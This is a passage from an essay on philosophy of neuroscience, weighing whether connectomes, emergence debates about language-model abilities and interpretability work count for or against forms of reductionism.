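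testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied by recalling why researchers wanted to interpret networks in the first place, which was partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in situations unlike the training data. The chip gives another reason for caution. Every transistor in it has one perfectly clear job, to act as a switch, and Jonas and Kording still could not recover its organisation. If Cammarata is right, he has found good parts to start from, and the remaining work is to explain how they combine.

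### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers also disagree over the word "emergent" as applied to language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples. In many, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), could not reliably judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its makers suggested that its design might be the cause, but PaLM, a model of the same general kind, could do the task with 540 billion parameters.

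In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. According to Quanta Magazine, they rescored addition problems by how much of each answer was right, and the sudden improvement became gradual.

Scores for three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite show how this works. Suppose that every answer has four digits and that the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁴, so the scores imply the following values of *p*:

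| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

By the first score, the two smaller models can hardly add, and the ability appears suddenly in the largest. By the second, the smallest model already gets a third of the digits right and the next about half, so the ability is partly present in the smaller models.

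Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, and found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers before their scores rose. But they thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has no parts to score separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a threshold applied to a smoothly changing quantity, which could explain some of these jumps. On a question with two options, for example, a model's answer changes from wrong to right when the probability it gives the right option rises from 49% to 51%.

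Some jumps may still be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, which all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain.

Neither result shows whether the abilities are emergent in the senses that matter for brains. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but the evidence concerned how smoothly performance rises from one model to the next. Within one model, no single weight can add numbers, and scrambling the weights would destroy the ability. Addition therefore fails Wimsatt's conditions and counts as emergent, even if it improves gradually with model size.

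Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter definition, in which a sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers can find a few large-scale variables inside the network that explain and predict it, so that knowing the individual weights adds nothing. Fluid dynamics similarly lets an engineer predict how water flows from its density and pressure without following the molecules. The requirement resembles Barnett and Seth's dynamical independence, but the description must also be much shorter.

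A possible example is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found that its internal activity contained a representation of the board. If this representation were enough to predict the network's moves, it would meet the definition. Krakauer and colleagues are unsure that it does, because the evidence that the representation causes the moves was weak, and a later study described the network's method as a large "bag of heuristics".

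They also distinguish systems that get their structure from simple parts, such as crystals, from systems that take it in from outside, such as brains and language models. Training on a vast amount of human writing may put an ability into the network piece by piece, in which case a sudden improvement could just mean that the last piece had been learned.

Krakauer and colleagues' definition conflicts with Bedau's. Under Bedau's, a short theory that predicts what a network will do would be a short cut, so the network's behaviour would not be weakly emergent. The same skill at addition could therefore be emergent for Wei and colleagues because small models lack it, emergent for Wimsatt because it depends on how the weights are arranged, and not yet emergent for Krakauer and colleagues because nobody has identified the right variables.

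### What a finished connectome would provide

Exact prediction and understanding can each exist without the other. A trained network's weights are enough to predict its every answer, but they may explain very little. The theory of the fly's compass explains why a patch of activity can persist in the dark, but it does not predict exactly where the patch will drift in a particular fly.

Jonas and Kording's experiments on the 6502 all depended on a simulation built from its wiring map. A complete connectome would be a smaller step toward simulating a brain, because neurons, unlike transistors, do not all respond in one known way. If researchers also measured the connection strengths, gains and chemicals, they could build a simulation that let them silence any neuron or test any drug. Such a simulation would be extremely valuable and could guide treatment even if nobody could explain how the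 brain worked. But researchers would then be in roughly the same position as those who study the interpretability of artificial neural networks today, who have complete access to their systems and still have much to explain about how they work.

Failing to understand such a simulation would not be evidence of strong emergence. The parts and connections of the 6502 or a trained network produce everything it does, yet people struggle to explain these systems. Laughlin complained that the worm's map baffles people, and it might continue to even if it included every quantity that affects the worm's behaviour.

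Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn, because the rules for these processes may be much simpler than the resulting brain. They note that the human genome holds at most six billion bits, many of them unrelated to the brain. Storing one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 17,000 times that, so most of the detail must come from elsewhere, such as experience or chance. They suggest that connectomics researchers concentrate on large-scale anatomy and recurring small circuits, which genes probably specify, instead of on which neuron connects to which.

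This advice suits a mouse or a person better than a fly. The strong connections in the fly's brain are largely the same from one individual to the next, so genes probably specify many of them. The exact partners of each neuron also mattered in Liu's model of the compass. In the mushroom body, the fly's learning centre, the wiring varies more, and a list of partners may be more like the weights of a trained network. Comparing the connectomes of flies raised in different conditions could help show which parts of the wiring depend on experience.

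## Which forms of reductionism the evidence counts against

Although the 6502 microprocessor consists only of transistors and wires, the standard methods of neuroscience failed to explain it. Whether this is a failure of reductionism depends on which of four theses the term refers to.

| Thesis | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | A brain consists entirely of its physical parts | Something in the brain that acts independently of its parts |
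| Predictive | Complete facts about the parts and their interactions would be enough to predict the whole | A model with every part measured in place that still fails |
| Explanatory | The best explanation of what a brain does is at the level of its parts | A better explanation at a higher level |
| Methodological | Research should start with the parts | A better record for research that starts elsewhere |

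Nobody has to accept or reject all four together. Anderson, for example, accepted the ontological thesis and still thought psychology needed its own research.

### What connectomics researchers have claimed

Hardly anyone in connectomics disputes the ontological thesis that the brain is entirely physical, and most of the field's critics don't dispute it either. Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, lists changeable features of the brain that a wiring map misses, such as ion channels, the shapes of dendrites, delays along axons, and electrical influences between neurons that don't share a synapse. All of these are physical. The main dispute is over conscious experience, and wiring experiments can't settle it.

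The predictive thesis has had defenders from the start. The team that mapped the worm's nervous system in 1986 wrote that the functional properties of a nervous system are "largely determined by the characteristics of the component neurons" and the pattern of synapses between them. Haueis and Slaby (2017), in *Connectomes as constitutively epistemic objects*, call this the fundamental presupposition of connectomics. The 1986 claim is more cautious than Seung's slogan "You are your connectome", because the characteristics of the neurons could include their gains.

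In a 2012 article, Winfried Denk, Kevin Briggman and Moritz Helmstaedter called structural neurobiology a "missing link to a mechanistic understanding of neural computation". That is a large claim, but it makes structure only part of the explanation. Brette complains that the article and Seung's book both treat reading memories from a connectome as a real possibility.

Methodological reductionism is the easiest form to find in practice. Bates, who works on fly circuits, recommends starting with small animals because their connectomes can provide a full inventory of neurons and connections to guide experiments. Bates also recommends tying circuits to specific behaviours, which is compatible with this approach.

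### Prediction from an incomplete list

Brette's main argument is that a nearly complete list of parts need not give a nearly correct account of the whole. A cell membrane, for example, is a closed surface of lipids that traps molecules inside the cell. A description with 99% of the lipids correct but one patch missing would be of a membrane with a hole, which traps nothing. If brain function is like this, adding detail to a simulation won't bring it steadily closer to a real brain.

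The two-neuron memory behaves like the membrane, since cutting one of its two connections abolishes it. But not every circuit does. The feeding model of Shiu and colleagues predicted most of the experimental results, even though the map behind it places fewer than half of the female fly's synapses between identified neurons. The membrane therefore shows what can go wrong, and experiments on each circuit are needed to find out how often it does.

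Haueis and Slaby doubt that a complete list will ever exist. Even the worm's diagram was a model built on simplifying assumptions. White's team combined images from four worms, ignored the differences between them, and sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes whose members it treated as interchangeable. Later researchers updated or added more than 3,000 contacts, but the map was still only about 90% complete. David Van Essen, one of the leaders of the Human Connectome Project, told Haueis in 2015 that there are connectomes at several scales, "none of them being comprehensive".

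They conclude that a connectome is a standard researchers keep revising, because there will always be another property of the connections to map. This seems right, and it matters for how people use the word "complete". The changing standard makes the predictive thesis harder to test, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false, because prediction doesn't always require a complete description. An engineer, for example, can predict whether a bridge will stand without an inventory of its atoms.

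Brette also compares the connectome with the genome. Biologists usually learn what a gene does by disabling it and looking at the organism, or by comparing many genomes, rather than by reading its sequence. He expects connectomes to be harder to learn from. Biologists can find the same gene in another individual, but the cortex has no obvious equivalent unit. Electron microscopy also requires a dead animal, so nobody can map a connectome, change it and watch what happens.

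These objections hold up better for mammals than for flies. Most fly neurons belong to types that researchers can recognise in other flies. Researchers can also silence a type in living flies to test a prediction from the map, much as they would disable a gene.

The experiments count against predicting activity from wiring alone, since the same connections can produce different rhythms. They don't refute the predictive thesis, partly because no one has properly tested it. Chaos doesn't refute it either. Small errors would ruin a long forecast of every neuron's activity, but the thesis assumes complete, error-free facts.

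### Two ways to explain how activity spreads

Suppose nine neurons are joined by eight two-way connections, and each neuron fires one step after any of its neighbours does. If the connections form a chain, activity that starts at one end takes eight steps to reach the other. If one neuron is instead a hub connected to all the others, activity that starts anywhere reaches every neuron within two steps. Activity spreads faster in the hub network because its neurons are closer together, on average 1.78 connections apart compared with 3.33 in the chain.

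A mechanistic explanation, of the kind the philosopher Carl Craver defends, describes the parts, what they do and how they are organised. Here, a neuron fires and excites the hub, which then fires and excites the other seven.

The philosophers Philippe Huneman and Daniel Kostic defend topological explanations, which cite a mathematical property of a network. For example, a signal can reach every neuron within two steps because no two neurons are more than two connections apart. It would spread more slowly if the neurons were connected in a chain. This explanation doesn't involve neurons firing, and it would work equally well for a rumour spreading among people. Huneman also points out that a network's shape, unlike a cause, need not come before what it explains.

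The mathematics guarantees the result only if activity passes along every connection. If the hub needs two active inputs before it fires, activity that starts in any other neuron goes no further than the hub. The same happens if the hub is inhibitory. So the topological explanation relies on some physiology that it doesn't describe.

Craver (2016) argues in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* that whether a network model explains something depends on what it is supposed to explain and what its nodes and links stand for. Many brain networks are maps of functional connectivity, in which the links are correlations and the nodes are often just patches of tissue chosen for convenience. Suppose an outside source drives nine unconnected neurons at once. Their activity would be correlated, and one neuron might correlate most strongly with the rest and look like a hub, but silencing it would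 not affect the others. Its activity would predict theirs without explaining it, as a barometer reading predicts a storm.

The reply comes from Kostic and Khalifa, in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*. They set out four conditions for reading a network explanation as a mechanistic one:

1. The nodes stand for real parts or their activities.
2. The links stand for real interactions.
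3. The network shows how the organisation of those parts is responsible for what happens.
4. What happens is at a higher level than the parts.

The standard example from the worm meets all four conditions, and in this case the two kinds of explanation coincide. The worm's nervous system is a "small-world" network, in which neighbours are densely interconnected and a few long-range links keep the path between any two neurons short, which would explain why signals spread through it efficiently.

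Kostic and Khalifa's counterexample is a 2011 study of 39 areas of the macaque cortex by Yusuke Adachi and colleagues. Some pairs of areas had correlated activity although no fibres joined them directly, only a route through a third area. To find out what determines how much such pairs contribute to functional connectivity, Adachi's team generated thousands of random networks. The number of connected trios of areas mattered most. Networks with the same number of trios as the macaque brain came much closer to matching this contribution than networks with the same clustering or networks that divided into groups as strongly.

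According to Kostic and Khalifa, this explanation fails the last two conditions. The count includes trios with no causal connection to the pairs in question, and a feature of the whole network explains how its parts behave, whereas a mechanistic explanation of this kind should use the parts to explain the whole.

A mechanist can fairly reply that few trios are likely to be truly cut off from any given pair, because cortical areas are heavily interconnected. The number of trios may only summarise many indirect routes, each of which is an ordinary mechanism.

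Kostic and Khalifa largely concede to Craver on correlations. One study of people with epilepsy found that average functional connectivity fell in patients whom a drug helped and rose in patients whom it didn't. Kostic and Khalifa accept that this change may only indicate whether the drug is working without explaining why, and they suggest requiring that nodes and links stand for real parts and interactions. Both sides can then agree that the hub explains the fast spread if the connections are real. They still disagree about whether the explanation also has to follow the activity from cell to cell.

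The strict form of the explanatory thesis is wrong. The fact that no two neurons are more than two connections apart is about the whole network, and it explains the speed better than a list of the eight excitations that carry the activity. The dispute is smaller than it sounds, though, because that fact still comes from the connectome. Shuffling the wiring in a model tests the same sort of claim by showing what would have happened if the network had been different.

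### The argument against decomposition

Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013), object to the claim that every good explanation in biology must ultimately rest on a mechanism. Their argument has two premises:

1. Localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation. Decomposition means dividing what a system does into simpler operations, and localization means assigning those operations to its parts.
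2. Systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both.

They conclude that philosophers must either stretch the idea of a mechanism to cover these explanations or admit that there are counterexamples.

A mechanist can reject the definition. The minimal one that Kostic and Khalifa borrow from the philosopher Stuart Glennan requires only that the parts interact in an organised way that brings about whatever needs explaining, not that each operation has its own location. But if the definition is so loose that any set of interacting things counts as a mechanism, the claim that all explanations are mechanistic has very little content. A follow-up chapter, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, argues that mechanists have always defined their position by localization and decomposition, and often still do.

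The other premise is flawed because a function can lack a location even when the parts that produce it have one. In the two-neuron memory, neither neuron stores the bit, and the memory results from each inhibiting the other. This explanation is still a decomposition, even though a search for "the memory neuron" would fail. The philosopher Carlos Zednik similarly interprets the models of network neuroscience as descriptions of mechanisms, using the worm as his example.

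Decomposition is difficult when the parts change with their surroundings. The follow-up chapter relies on this point, citing context and constraints that come from the whole system, and denies that the problem is an artefact of network methods. Neurons in the crab's stomach ganglion do change in this way, and physiologists have dealt with it by measuring them under each modulator. That makes decomposition laborious. It would perhaps be hopeless for a brain in which every neuron's response depended on all the others, but nobody has shown that any brain is like that.

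### Starting from behaviour

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), direct their criticism at the methodological thesis. John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, later co-wrote the paper on emergence in language models. The worm is one of their examples, since biologists know its genome, its cell types and its wiring, and their grasp of how these produce its behaviour remains "frustratingly incomplete". Their argument goes roughly like this:

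1. Describing a system, or knowing how to change it, is not the same as understanding it.
2. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce several behaviours.
3. Behaviour is an emergent property of circuits, so researchers must study it in its own right.
4. Neural data make sense only in the light of hypotheses about what the animal is doing and how.

So in most cases, they conclude, the careful study of behaviour should come first.

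Their example of intervention without understanding is Parkinson's disease. Losing dopamine makes patients move slowly, and restoring it partly relieves the slowness, but this doesn't explain why they are slow. Tests of patients' movements suggested that they have less implicit motivation to move fast, because the balance they strike between effort and accuracy has shifted. Researchers can predict everything a trained artificial network does without understanding it, which is the best answer to the objection that someone who could predict the result of every intervention would have little left to understand.

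The best example for the argument from different circuits also shows a weakness in it. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths and that certain neurons fire only when both signals arrive together, so which neuron fires indicates the sound's direction. Physiologists later largely confirmed this in barn owls, while gerbils turned out to locate sounds differently. Krakauer and colleagues take this to show that no single circuit reveals a general principle. But both animals can locate sounds, and researchers had to study their circuits to find out that they do it differently.

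Flocking birds are their example of emergence. No one could find the rules of flocking by dissecting a bird, but watching flocks suggested simple ones, such as steering towards the average heading of one's neighbours. This is good evidence that the search for rules should start with the whole flock. But the rules describe what each bird does, and a simulation produces the flock by applying them to individual birds, so the explanation is still about parts and their interactions.

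The remaining claim is that neural data need behavioural hypotheses. In Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*, Rafael Yuste, who develops tools for recording from many neurons, says that criticism based on the microprocessor is misplaced. He argues that groups of neurons have states that recording one cell at a time would not reveal. Krakauer and colleagues reply that studying many neurons instead of one achieves little without a theory that connects their activity to behaviour.

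Seung's work on Dm3 cells is a partial counterexample, because he proposed what they do from the wiring, with no behaviour in mind. But he already knew from decades of recordings in mammals what a cell tuned to lines looks like, so his hypothesis drew partly on higher-level ideas. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that an engineer trying to understand the chip would begin by studying the game as people play it, but that would mostly reveal the game's program, since the same chip runs every game.

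The record of connectomics so far counts against starting with the parts and nothing else, because most successful fly models depended on earlier work that had established what the circuit was for. It doesn't show that mapping should wait for such work. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, an interview about the paper, includes a defence of the old strategy of isolating simple fragments of behaviour, such as those the spinal cord can produce alone, and hoping to reassemble them later.

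Brette would put theory ahead of both. He argues that no existing theory of brain function fits the observations researchers already have, so a shortage of data can't be what holds theories back. He adds that wiring doesn't help much in choosing between broad theories, because each is compatible with many kinds of wiring.

His colleague Bernhard Englitz answered that many models assume random connections, and that a connectome would at least supply the right statistics. He worried more about the cost, and suggested that it might be cheaper to wait, since the cost of reading a genome fell steeply after the Human Genome Project. He also thought the aim should be the right statistics, not the exact structure. Some properties of fly models have since been found to disappear when only the neurons' exact partners change, so the right statistics are not enough to reproduce those properties.

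### Whether to leave these questions alone

In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026), the Harvard biologist Bence Ölveczky describes losing confidence in those approaches. Early in his career he studied how the retina processes motion and how zebra finches sing. He could follow the signals from one group of cells to the next and see a complex computation break down into a series of simple ones. He then turned to the cortex, and he writes that many complex behaviours have not been explained this way and that explaining them may require a new concept of "understanding".

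His experience is evidence about the explanatory thesis, but it is hard to know how strong. The retina, the song system and the fly's feeding circuit all have recognisable stages, and the feeding circuit is only three or four synapses long. The cortex has far more routes between any two points, and the largest finished map of it covers a cubic millimetre. It could be hard to explain because measurements are missing or because no short explanation exists. Artificial networks make the second possibility easier to believe, because they are hard to explain even though they can be measured completely.

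On the same day in October 2026, Kording, in *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, advised his colleagues not to take sides in philosophical disputes like these, at least most of the time. Krakauer and colleagues had rejected this attitude nine years earlier, writing that "there is no escape from philosophy". They argued that any scientist who calls a result important is making a judgement that the data can't supply.

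Quietism is easier to defend for some of the four theses than for others. A laboratory would run the same experiments whether or not a brain is anything over and above its parts, and whether or not a being who knew all the facts could predict it. The other two theses affect what people do. For example, the choice between funding a mouse connectome and funding better studies of mouse behaviour depends partly on where research should start.

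Neuroscientists also have to decide what counts as an explanation. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that they are divided over whether foundation models, large networks trained to predict the brain's responses, will help people understand how brains work. Those whose goal is accurate prediction will want more of these models, while those who want a compact account of the mechanism may not. Even if the field doesn't discuss the question, grant reviewers will have to settle it when they choose what to fund.
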